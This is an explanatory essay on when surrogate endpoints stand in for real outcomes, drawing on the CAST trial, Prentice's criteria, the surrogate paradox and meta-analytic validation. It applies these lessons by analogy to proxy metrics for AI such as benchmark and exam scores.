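# When Proxy Metrics Can Stand In for Real Benefit from AI: Lessons from Surrogate Endpoints in Medicine

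## What is a proxy metric, and why does medicine test proxies before trusting them?

A proxy metric is a measure that people use in place of the result they care about, usually because it is available sooner or costs less to collect. Doctors monitor a patient's blood pressure because they want to prevent a stroke years later. AI developers use benchmark scores, which measure performance on a fixed set of tasks, to judge whether a system will be useful. Medicine has relied on proxies for decades, and when one stands in for patient benefit in a clinical trial, researchers call it a surrogate endpoint. Some treatments have improved a surrogate but harmed patients. The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in the United States, Canada and Sweden in 1987.

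### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, often without noticing them. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that patients with many of these beats died at four times the usual rate. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats very well. US regulators had approved the first two for serious rhythm disorders, and doctors came to favor them during the 1980s because they worked better and were easier to tolerate than older drugs. Since the extra beats were associated with sudden death, doctors reasoned that suppressing them should prevent it.

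There were already grounds for doubt, because earlier trials of rhythm drugs had not shown fewer deaths. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, had reduced deaths, but nobody knew whether they did so by calming the rhythm or in some other way, according to a summary of the study, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute therefore sponsored a trial to test whether calming the rhythm reduced deaths.

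The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave each recruit one or more of the three drugs and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 percent. They then randomly assigned each remaining patient to stay on the drug that had worked or receive a placebo. This made the trial an unusually clean test of the proxy, because a drug had already reduced the extra beats of everyone in it. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients, follow them for three years and look for a 30 percent fall in sudden deaths.

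The investigators planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit. They reasoned that the trial's purpose was not to prove harm, and that no safety board would let a harmful trial run long enough to prove it. Before the first patient enrolled, the trial's independent monitoring board asked for stricter evidence of benefit and added a warning line for harm. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. It had chosen not to know which group was which, and it kept to that choice because only about 5 percent of the expected deaths had occurred. By April 1989 the results had crossed the warning line, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

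*Preliminary report* (1989) presented the figures that August, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial. DeMets and Friedman give the final count, which includes events that clinics reported late.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Preliminary count: patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| **Final count: patients** | 755 | 743 |
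| Deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| of which from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| of which from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| of which not from the heart | 3 | 5 |

In the preliminary figures, the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final count gives a ratio of about 2.4, so later accounts, which often say the drugs tripled the risk, are a little high. Moricizine, the weakest of the three at suppressing extra beats, looked slightly favourable at first, and the investigators tested it in a second trial. This time they compared it with placebo from the first dose, and in the first two weeks 17 patients on the drug died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo.

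Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke, according to a Cleveland cardiologist's editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). Their doctors could hardly have noticed the harm. The patients in question had recently had heart attacks, and their heart tracings looked better than before. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with thirty such patients would have seen about two deaths in ten months instead of one.

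### Outcomes, proxies and effects

The *target outcome* is the result people care about for its own sake. In CAST, the target outcome was survival and the *proxy metric* was the number of extra beats. A *treatment effect* is the difference an intervention makes to a measure, compared with what would have happened without it. A treatment has a separate effect on each measure. The CAST drugs greatly reduced the number of extra beats but also lowered survival.

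Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so they compare groups of patients instead. A *randomised trial* assigns people by chance to a treatment group or a comparison group. On average, this balances the groups in every respect, including those nobody has thought to measure. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the statistics of surrogates, explains that investigators can then attribute a difference in deaths to the treatment.

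Before CAST, cardiologists' evidence came from comparing patients who happened to have many extra beats with patients who happened to have few. Maloney notes that the extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped. But comparing different people could not show what would happen to a given person once a drug took the beats away.

US agencies have since built this distinction into their vocabulary. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, keep a joint glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). In it a clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives. A *surrogate endpoint* replaces a direct measure of such an outcome in a trial. It is not itself the benefit, and researchers use it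 because they expect it to predict the benefit. The group sorts surrogates by the evidence behind that expectation:

- A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation.
- A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale, from biological mechanism or from patterns of disease in populations, but too little clinical data to confirm it.
- A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit.

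The working group's chapter *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as a validated proxy for the damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels. The listing doesn't cover heart attacks or strokes, which some drugs that lower A1c appear to have made more common. So a proxy is validated only for a particular outcome, within some range of treatments.

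Extra heartbeats would have counted as a reasonably likely surrogate at best. The working group cites CAST as a warning, because the proxy had a plausible mechanism and population data behind it, yet the trial found no benefit. It concludes that a surrogate must correlate with the outcome across individuals, and that normally several randomised trials must also show that the effect on the proxy predicted the effect on the outcome. How much evidence a regulator should require before acting on a proxy is a separate question, and requiring either too much or too little can do harm.

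### Why anyone uses a proxy

A pilot study of about 500 patients was enough to establish that the drugs suppressed extra beats. To find out whether the drugs saved lives, the CAST investigators planned for nearly nine times as many patients, three years of follow-up and, on their first estimate, 425 sudden deaths.

Rare events are one reason for the gap. If few patients in a trial will have a heart attack or catch HIV, the trial has to be large or long to distinguish a real difference between the two groups from luck. Another reason is that many factors decide how a patient feels or how long the patient lives, as *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, a short 2020 guide for doctors by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, points out. A treatment that acts on one of these factors has only a small effect on the final outcome, and detecting a small effect takes a large trial.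 The treatment usually acts more directly on a proxy, so its effect on the proxy is larger.

Waiting also costs money. The Institute for Progress says in *Proxy Praxis* (2025) that an additional trial year can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, including lost time on patent. It cites an estimate that each year cut from the time to market raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. The institute is not neutral, since it wants faster trials. But long trials harm patients too, most of all those with a fatal illness and no treatment. And where good drugs already exist, as for high blood pressure, it would be unethical to test a new one against placebo until enough people have strokes.

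### How a proxy goes wrong

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets used causal diagrams to explain why plausible surrogates fail. Fleming later explained these diagrams with medical examples in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

For a proxy to stand in reliably for the outcome, the disease must affect the outcome only by changing the proxy, and the treatment must act only on that causal pathway and have no other effects. Any effect the treatment has on the proxy then leads to an effect on the outcome.

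A proxy can also predict an outcome without affecting it, when the disease causes each of them separately. For example, pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. Giving the mother interleukin-2 raises her count, but Fleming concludes that this does nothing for the baby, because the CD4 count plays no part in how the virus is transmitted. Correlation is enough for prognosis, so a doctor can still use the count to identify mothers at high risk, but it is not enough to show that raising the count will help.

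A disease may also cause the outcome in several ways, only one of which involves the proxy. Some hospital patients carry gut bacteria called enterococci that resist the antibiotic vancomycin and can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would have needed more than 1,000 patients, so researchers were interested in counting the patients whose guts tested clear of the bacteria instead. But the bacteria also live on the skin, and they can persist in the gut at levels too low for the test to detect. A drug could therefore produce clear test results while leaving much of the risk of infection.

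Relying on a proxy can also hide a real benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, suffer serious infections, and researchers hoped that gamma-interferon would help the body kill bacteria. They planned to measure only bacterial killing, partly to spare half the children three placebo injections a week. But they worried that the proxy might mislead them, so they ran a trial with a clinical endpoint. The drug reduced that endpoint by 70 percent but had no effect on bacterial killing. If they had measured only bacterial killing, they would probably have dropped a treatment that worked.

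Finally, the treatment may affect the outcome by routes that have nothing to do with the proxy, or even with the disease. Patients with kidney failure are often anaemic, and those with more red cells live longer. One trial compared a high dose of epogen, a drug that stimulates red cell production, with the standard dose. In the trial's data, each 10-point rise in haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points, which should have cut deaths by at least a quarter, but deaths rose by 30 percent. Fleming thinks blood clots were part of the reason.

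He puts CAST in the same group, which is probably right, though the trial did not show how the drugs killed patients. The harm went beyond heart rhythm, since deaths and cardiac arrests from other heart causes stood at 17 against 5 in the final count. Counting extra beats could not have detected that harm.

### The same inference in claims about AI

None of these papers is about AI, so the comparison from here on is an analogy. In both medicine and AI, people measure an early result, see it improve, and draw a conclusion about a later, more important result.

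An AI system might help radiologists find more cancers in a screening programme whose target outcome is lives saved. Finding more cancers saves lives only if the additional cancers would have done harm and treating them sooner works better than treating them later. If most of them would never have caused harm, the detection count is not on the causal path to saving lives, much like the CD4 count, and patients still go through treatment.

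Another proxy is a language model's score on a medical licensing exam, where the target outcome is that patients get better. Medical knowledge surely contributes to that, but patients also have to describe the right symptoms, understand the answer and act on it, and the exam tests none of this. The exam score is also a weaker starting point than the cardiologists' count of extra beats, because it doesn't measure an effect on anyone, while the count at least measured a drug's effect on patients.

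Programmers with an AI assistant may write more code, and their employer may conclude that the product has improved. The worry here is closer to the epogen case, because the assistant can raise output while also giving colleagues more to review or leaving the company with software that fewer of its staff understand. The amount of code written doesn't measure either of those problems.

These cases are harder than the medical ones in one respect, because "the product improved" can mean several things, while everyone in CAST agreed on what a death was. A company has to say which meaning it intends before it can check its proxy. Then it has to ask, as cardiologists did in 1987, when a gain on the proxy justifies believing that the target outcome has improved.

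## What must be true for a gain on a proxy to imply a gain in the outcome?

Researchers in the 1980s used the word "surrogate" for almost any early measure that correlated with the outcome. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989) proposed a stricter definition, under which a proxy is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the proxy is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

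This definition concerns only whether a treatment has an effect, not how large the effect is. Prentice thought a criterion about size would be much harder to apply. The definition also makes a surrogate specific to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing two cholesterol drugs. Smoking records could show whether an education programme is likely to prevent lung cancer, but not whether a pill is likely to.

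### Prentice's criteria

Let T be the treatment (1 if a patient receives it, 0 if not), S the proxy and Y the outcome. Prentice wrote his criteria for survival times. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restated them for outcomes that either happen or don't, which makes them easier to follow. The main criterion is:

P(Y = 1 | S, T) = P(Y = 1 | S)

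Once we know a patient's proxy result (S), knowing which treatment the patient received must not change our estimate of the chance of a good outcome (Y = 1). The proxy must also predict the outcome, so P(Y = 1 | S) must differ from P(Y = 1).

An invented example shows why this is enough. Suppose 50 percent of untreated patients reach some target on the proxy. Good outcomes follow in 80 percent of these successes and in 40 percent of the failures, so 60 percent of untreated patients do well overall. The treatment raises proxy success to 70 percent. If the main criterion holds, the 80 and 40 percent rates also apply to treated patients, and we can predict their outcomes:

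0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

The treatment affects this sum only by changing the share of successes. If that share had stayed at 50 percent, the outcome would have stayed at 60 percent.

When a proxy has more than two categories, a treatment can change the proxy a great deal without changing the outcome, even if both criteria hold. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, demonstrate this with an artificial trial of 1,000 patients. The outcome rates in the bottom, middle and top proxy categories are 20, 50 and 80 percent, regardless of treatment. The treatment raises the share of patients in the top category from 30 to 50 percent, but also raises the share in the bottom category from 10 to 30 percent, so the outcome rate is 56 percent in both groups. Prentice had excluded such exact cancellation with a further condition.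 He expected this condition to do little harm in practice, but said that researchers must justify it whenever they infer an effect on the outcome from an effect on the proxy.

### Why the main criterion is so strict

The treatment must not affect the outcome except through the proxy, even by side effects nobody has discovered yet. The criterion must also hold at every value of the proxy. Prentice applied this to mammography, where some of his colleagues were studying whether counts of advanced breast cancers could replace counts of breast cancer deaths. Among women without an advanced diagnosis, screening must make no difference to the risk of dying from breast cancer, so "advanced" has to cover nearly every dangerous tumour. Screening must also make no difference among women with an advanced diagnosis, so the category has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women in it have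 the same outlook. It's not obvious that any definition meets both requirements.

The criterion is also awkward to test, because researchers have to show that a difference is absent. Buyse and Molenberghs use a trial of interferon-alpha for macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The proxy was losing two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the outcome was losing three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful, with 54 percent of treated patients losing three lines against 38 percent on placebo. Among patients who had already lost two lines at six months, the shares who lost three by one year were nearly equal, at 81 and 79 percent. Among those who had not, 9 of 40 on the drug and 9 of 65 on placebo lost three lines, or about 23 and 14 percent. Buyse and Molenberghs count the criterion as satisfied. With so few patients, though, the results are also consistent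 with the drug doing considerable extra harm that the proxy missed.

The comparison can mislead even in a very large trial, because it sorts patients by something measured after treatment began. In a version of the invented example, half of the patients in each group are sturdy and half are frail, but nobody has measured this difference. Without treatment, the sturdy patients meet the proxy target and the frail ones don't. Sturdy patients have an 80 percent chance of a good outcome and frail patients a 40 percent chance, whether or not they meet the target. The treatment gets 20 of every 100 patients, all of them frail, to meet the target and has no other effect.

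Sixty percent of patients do well in both groups, so the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Among patients who succeed on the proxy, the untreated ones are all sturdy, and 80 percent of them do well. The 70 treated successes are 50 sturdy patients and 20 frail ones, and 48 of the 70, or 69 percent, do well. The treatment seems to harm successful patients by 11 percentage points, although it has harmed nobody. Randomisation balanced the two full groups, but the treatment then changed which patients counted as successes. This proxy would rightly fail Prentice's test, but a researcher would be wrong to take the gap for a side effect.

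Hidden differences can also cancel out a real side effect, making the criterion appear to hold when it shouldn't. The review *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* traces the problem to factors that affect both the proxy and the outcome, which Prentice's criteria leave out. Comparing patients who happen to have the same proxy value is not the same as setting that value by experiment.

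Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which found important differences between its groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to help and may never fully undo the earlier damage.

### The proportion of the effect that a proxy explains

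Few proxies will satisfy a criterion this strict exactly, so Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how close a proxy comes. They estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, once as it stands (β) and once after adjusting for the proxy (β-adjusted). The proportion of the treatment effect explained is:

PE = 1 − β-adjusted / β

If the proxy captures everything, the adjusted effect is zero and PE is 1. If adjusting changes nothing, PE is 0.

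They applied the formula to a trial in which 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol took either the drug cholestyramine or a placebo for about seven years. The drug lowered the log odds of a heart attack or death from heart disease by an estimated 0.261, or by 0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol at one year. PE is therefore 1 − 0.131/0.261, or about 0.50, which means that lower cholesterol accounts for an estimated half of the benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 5.91, so the trial shows little more than that cholesterol explains some of the effect.

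The interval is wide because PE is a ratio, and the effect in its denominator was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues conclude that the effect should be at least four times its standard error. Even with an effect that large and a perfect proxy, a trial like this one would have a 92 percent chance of showing that the proxy explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25 percent chance of showing that it explains three quarters. Buyse and Molenberghs add that treatment effects this large are rare.

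There are two other reasons not to rely on the figure. A single cholesterol reading is a noisy measure of cholesterol over seven years, and noise in measuring a proxy leaves part of the effect unexplained even when the proxy itself is perfect. The figure also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the proxy explains 50 percent of an effect measured in log odds and 73 percent of the same effect measured in excess odds.

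PE can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it isn't really a proportion. Suppose the treatment in the invented example also has a side effect that lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome by 4 points. The gain through the proxy is 8 points, so the net gain is 4. After adjustment for the proxy the effect is −4, and PE is 1 − (−4/4) = 2, which would mean that the proxy explains 200 percent of the benefit. *Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (Agniel, Parast and Hejblum, 2020) gives conditions that keep PE between 0 and 1. Roughly, the treatment must move the proxy towards values that go with better outcomes, and any effect that remains after adjustment must point the same way as the total effect. A harmful side effect violates the second condition, and side effects are a large part of why people worry about proxies.

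### The surrogate paradox

Now let the side effect cost 10 points instead of 4.

| Per 100 patients | Untreated | Treated, no side effect | Treated, 10-point harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy successes | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| of which good outcomes | 40 (80%) | 56 (80%) | 49 (70%) |
| Proxy failures | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| of which good outcomes | 20 (40%) | 12 (40%) | 9 (30%) |
| **All good outcomes** | **60** | **68** | **58** |

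The treatment improves the proxy by 20 points, and proxy success improves the outcome, but the treatment still leaves patients worse off, at 58 percent instead of 60. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. It occurs here because the treatment's direct harm is 10 points, and any direct harm above 8 outweighs the gain through the proxy. PE is 1 − (−10/−2) = −4.

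Only a comparison of final outcomes between treated and untreated patients would reveal the harm. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the outcome would not, because treated patients who succeed on the proxy still do far better than those who fail (70 versus 30 percent).

Averages can hide a milder version of the problem. With the 4-point side effect, the treatment still raises good outcomes from 60 to 64 percent, but it may harm some patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which the treatment harms some people even though it worsens nobody's proxy and a better proxy worsens nobody's outcome. If researchers can rule out that case, they have also ruled out the paradox in averages.

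### Three routes to the paradox

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of possible proxies for brain disease, presents them as questions to ask about any proxy.

*Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the proxy?* The table shows such a case, and direct harm is the most likely explanation of the CAST result.

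*Might something else cause both the proxy and the outcome?* Frailty did in the earlier example. The 20-point gain on the proxy brought no benefit, so even a slight side effect would have made the treatment harmful overall.

*Might the treatment improve the proxy in people who don't benefit from that improvement?* Suppose that the proxy doesn't affect the outcome for 60 of 100 patients, while the other 40 do well only if they succeed on it. A treatment makes 25 of the 60 succeed on the proxy and 5 of the 40 fail. The proxy success rate rises by 20 percentage points, but 5 fewer patients do well, even though the treatment has no side effects. An AI tutor could do the same if it raised practice scores among pupils who would have passed anyway but confused a few who were struggling.

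Answering "probably not" to all three is a matter of judgement, so statisticians have looked for conditions that guarantee a proxy is safe to rely on. In the simplest case, Chen and colleagues call a proxy consistent if the direction of the treatment's effect on the proxy and the direction of the proxy's effect on the outcome together correctly predict the direction of the treatment's effect on the outcome. Their conditions rule out a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome. They also require that, within every group of people who share the same hidden common causes of the proxy and the outcome, the treatment never makes proxy success less likely and proxy success never makes a good outcome less likely. Nobody can check these last two requirements, because the groups can't be observed.

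Later work replaced these with conditions on observable quantities, such as those in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). A simple set appears in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026):

- Better proxy values go with better outcomes in each group.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the proxy upwards, or at least nowhere downwards.
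- At every proxy value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same value.

In the table, the 10-point harm violates the last condition, since 70 percent of treated successes do well, compared with 80 percent of untreated ones. The frailty example violates it too, with 69 percent compared with 80. These conditions are much weaker than Prentice's criterion, because they allow the treatment to have extra benefits that the proxy misses. But researchers can check the last condition only in a trial that measured final outcomes under the same treatment. For a new treatment, they have to assume it holds, though evidence from earlier trials of similar treatments can support that assumption.

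### Two ways to say what a causal proxy is

Statisticians have tried to express the idea behind Prentice's criterion in explicitly causal terms. Both main attempts start from *potential outcomes*, which assume that each patient has one proxy value that would occur with the treatment and one that would occur without it, though we see only one of them.

*Principal stratification*, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, sorts patients into strata by that pair of values. In the frailty example, 50 of every 100 patients would succeed on the proxy either way, 30 would fail either way, and 20 would succeed only with the treatment. The treatment can't change a patient's stratum, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum is fair, unlike comparing patients with the same observed proxy. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) explains that Frangakis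 and Rubin required the treatment to have no effect on the outcome among patients whose proxy it would not change, a condition they called causal necessity.

In the frailty example, the treatment affects nobody's outcome, so causal necessity holds even though the gain on the proxy brings no benefit. For this reason, Frangakis and Rubin also wanted the proxy to predict the outcome well in future studies that measure only the proxy. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, extended this idea with a surface that relates the treatment's effect on the proxy to its effect on the outcome. Chen and colleagues show that the paradox can occur even with a proxy that meets the formal definition of a principal surrogate.

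In practice, no trial shows who is in which stratum. Of the 70 treated people who succeeded, 50 would have succeeded anyway, but the data don't identify which 50. Even to calculate the sizes of the strata, we have to assume that the treatment never turns a success into a failure.

*Mediation analysis* divides the treatment's effect on the outcome into a part that runs through the proxy and a direct part that doesn't. The direct part is the effect the treatment would have on a patient if the proxy were held at the value it would have had without treatment. In the table's right-hand column, the total effect of −2 points is the sum of a gain of 8 through the proxy and a direct loss of 10.

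That imagined combination never occurs in a patient whose proxy the treatment changes, so researchers have to infer its outcome from other patients. The inference is valid only if they have measured every common cause of the proxy and the outcome. Randomising the treatment doesn't remove this requirement, because the proxy itself isn't randomised. In the frailty example, an analyst who didn't know about frailty would report a benefit of about 6 points through the proxy and a direct harm of about 6 points, when both effects are zero.

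Agniel and colleagues point out that a proxy may capture a treatment's effect on the outcome without being a mediator, that is, without lying on the path between the treatment and the outcome. A blood marker that rises and falls with the true mediator could do this, as long as the treatments being compared affect the marker only through that mediator.

### What learned surrogates add

Drug companies and technology companies usually have many early measures and can combine them into a single score. The obvious method is to train a model to predict the outcome from the measures and use its prediction in place of the outcome. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that this is reliable if the treatment acts only through the measures and nothing else causes both the measures and the outcome. Otherwise the model learns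 associations, like the one between frailty and the proxy, that the treatment doesn't act through.

A better-known method, the *surrogate index* of the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, adds data about people from before the treatment, which can adjust for measured common causes. But it still requires Prentice's main criterion to hold after that adjustment, and the link between the early measures and the outcome to be the same in the old data and the new experiment. Using many early measures makes the criterion more plausible, since fewer paths are likely to bypass them all, but it doesn't help with a side effect that none of them detects.

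Margueritte and colleagues train a score so that the treatment's average effect on it matches the average effect on the outcome among similar people. They tested this on a randomised trial of early support for premature babies of low birth weight, using developmental tests up to 24 months to predict the effect on IQ at 36 months. In the held-out part of the trial, the programme raised IQ by 6.5 points. Their best method estimated 5.5, with an interval from about 2.8 to 8, and had the smallest average error of the ten methods they compared. All ten methods estimated a benefit using data available a year before the IQ results. The intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. Because the training data came from the same trial, the test shows that the score works for new children on the same programme, which is much easier than predicting the effect of a new programme.

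Flexible models can also make a result look more certain than it is. Agniel and colleagues examine a learned surrogate that avoids the paradox by using separate prediction formulas for treated and untreated people. If the early measures have no predictive value, each formula returns its group's average outcome from the first study. A second study using this surrogate will then reproduce the first study's result almost exactly, whatever effect the treatment now has, and the result will look more certain the weaker the measures are.

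Many combinations of individual effects can fit the same data, a problem that also affects principal stratification. Earlier methods assumed a convenient combination. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the score that performs best under the least favourable combination within a range the analyst considers plausible. If the proxy and outcome could move in opposite directions given the data, the score shrinks towards zero, which in effect means the proxy should not be used. This caution reduces predictive accuracy somewhat when the proxy is good. The demonstration is also an easy test, because it uses the change in kidney function at 18 months to stand in for the change in the same measure at two years.

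## How is a proxy checked against past trials, and how reliable is the check?

Statisticians check a proxy by comparing many trials, because a single trial can't show whether the proxy's link to the outcome will hold for the next treatment. If the treatments that improved the proxy most also improved the outcome most, researchers can use a new treatment's effect on the proxy to predict its effect on the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues formalized this approach in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000).

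### How the method works

The analyst first takes each trial separately and estimates two treatment effects: α, the effect on the proxy, and β, the effect on the outcome. Each trial becomes one point on a graph, and the analyst fits a line through the points:

predicted β = a + b × α

The slope, b, gives the extra effect on the outcome that goes with each extra unit of effect on the proxy. The intercept, a, should be near zero, since a treatment that leaves a good proxy unchanged should also leave the outcome unchanged. The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in β between trials that α accounts for:

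R² = covariance(α, β)² / (variance(α) × variance(β))

R² ranges from 0, where the effect on the proxy doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where the prediction is exact.

This formula refers to the treatments' true effects, but a trial provides only estimates. The estimated effects on the proxy and the outcome come from the same patients, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the treatment group happens to contain healthier people, the treatment will look better on both. The full version of the method therefore separates the variation in true effects between trials from the errors within each trial.

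That step needs a lot of data. In simulations with little variation between trials, the software could fit the full model in 98 percent of runs with 50 trials but only 44 percent of runs with 10. When the fit fails, analysts have to use a simpler model, and the simplest option is to draw the line through the unadjusted estimates.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. The proxy was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival. Four trials are too few to fit a reliable line, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a small trial, which gave them 50 units. The simple version gave an R² of 0.94 with a standard error of 0.02. A version that separated out the sampling error gave 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.10, so the simple version made the result look much more certain than it was.

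The two smaller trials provided new data for testing the method. In one of them, the treatment lengthened the time to progression by about 28 percent. From that, the method predicted 19 percent longer survival, using only data from the hospitals in the larger trials. Survival was actually 15 percent longer, but the prediction's margin of error was wide enough to include no benefit.

Someone planning a trial needs to know the smallest effect on the proxy from which they can predict some effect on the outcome. R² doesn't provide this number, but Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure of the same name that does. To find it, researchers draw a 95 percent prediction interval around the line fitted to past trials and look for the point where the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. A loose relationship or a small number of trials widens the interval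 and raises the threshold.

### A proxy can work for patients and fail for treatments

The method also distinguishes two kinds of surrogacy that are easy to confuse. *Individual-level surrogacy* means that patients with better proxy values have better outcomes, after allowing for the treatment they received and the trial they were in. *Trial-level surrogacy* means that treatments with larger effects on the proxy have larger effects on the outcome. Doctors can use individual-level surrogacy to judge a patient's prospects, but judging a new drug by its effect on the proxy requires trial-level surrogacy.

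In *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) found that patients in one set of cancer trials lived significantly longer if their tumours shrank. But the drugs that shrank more tumours did not reliably lengthen survival. One possible reason is that the patients whose tumours responded were already likely to live longer.

Their own analysis used ten trials with 3,089 patients who had advanced colorectal cancer. The proxy was *progression-free survival*, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies. Its correlation with survival was 0.82 across patients, and the correlation between treatment effects on the two was 0.99 across trials. The surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.86, so a drug had to lower the rate of progression or death by at least 14 percent before they could predict longer survival.

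This result depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients, which found unusually large benefits on both measures. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold rose to a 23 percent reduction. The researchers found nothing wrong with the trial and kept it in, but they also fitted a second line that gives less weight to extreme points. For a drug that lowers the rate of progression by 20 percent, the original line predicts a 14 percent lower death rate, and the second line predicts only a 6 percent lower rate.

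Later evidence supports the weaker figure. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) collected 18 published meta-analyses of colorectal cancer trials and found a median R² of 0.55 for progression-free survival in advanced disease, equivalent to a correlation of 0.74. Disease-free survival, the equivalent proxy for patients who have had early tumours removed, had a much higher median R² of 0.92.

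In 2013, an international group analysed 20 trials in advanced stomach cancer, with 4,069 patients, and could not validate progression-free survival as a proxy (reported in Oba, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020). It found only a moderate correlation between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival. Whether the proxy works probably depends on what happens between progression and death, including how long patients live and which other treatments they receive. In advanced ovarian cancer, most patients die within a year of progression. That helps to explain why the proxy tracks survival so closely there, but it also means that using the proxy saves little time.

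### Late-stage cancer as a proxy for cancer death

Screening trials have a stronger reason to use a proxy. Few healthy people die of any one cancer, so a trial that counts deaths often needs tens of thousands of participants and one to two decades. Many researchers would like to count late-stage diagnoses instead, usually those at stage III or IV, when a cancer has grown or spread widely. Screening is supposed to save lives by finding cancers before that point.

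Three teams have checked this proxy against past trials since 2024 and reached different conclusions. One team, led by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, examined 41 trials. The slopes in the table show how many percentage points of reduction in cancer deaths went with each point of reduction in late-stage cancer.

| Cancer | Trials | Correlation (95% confidence interval) | Slope |
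|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | 4 | 0.99 (0.51 to 1.00) | 1.15 |
| Lung | 12 | 0.92 (0.72 to 0.98) | 0.75 |
| Breast | 6 | 0.70 (−0.26 to 0.96) | 0.28 |
| Colorectal | 11 | 0.39 (−0.27 to 0.80) | 0.40 |
| Prostate | 4 | −0.69 (−0.99 to 0.81) | −3.58 |

The team concluded that late-stage cancer may be a suitable proxy for deaths from some cancers but not others. IARC's *Cancer Screening metrics* (2024) adds that researchers can't use this proxy to draw conclusions about how the new blood tests that look for many cancers at once affect deaths, because the relationship between late-stage cancer and deaths differs among those cancers. The low figures are also uncertain, since the intervals for the colorectal trials include both no relationship and a strong one, and those for the prostate trials include almost any relationship.

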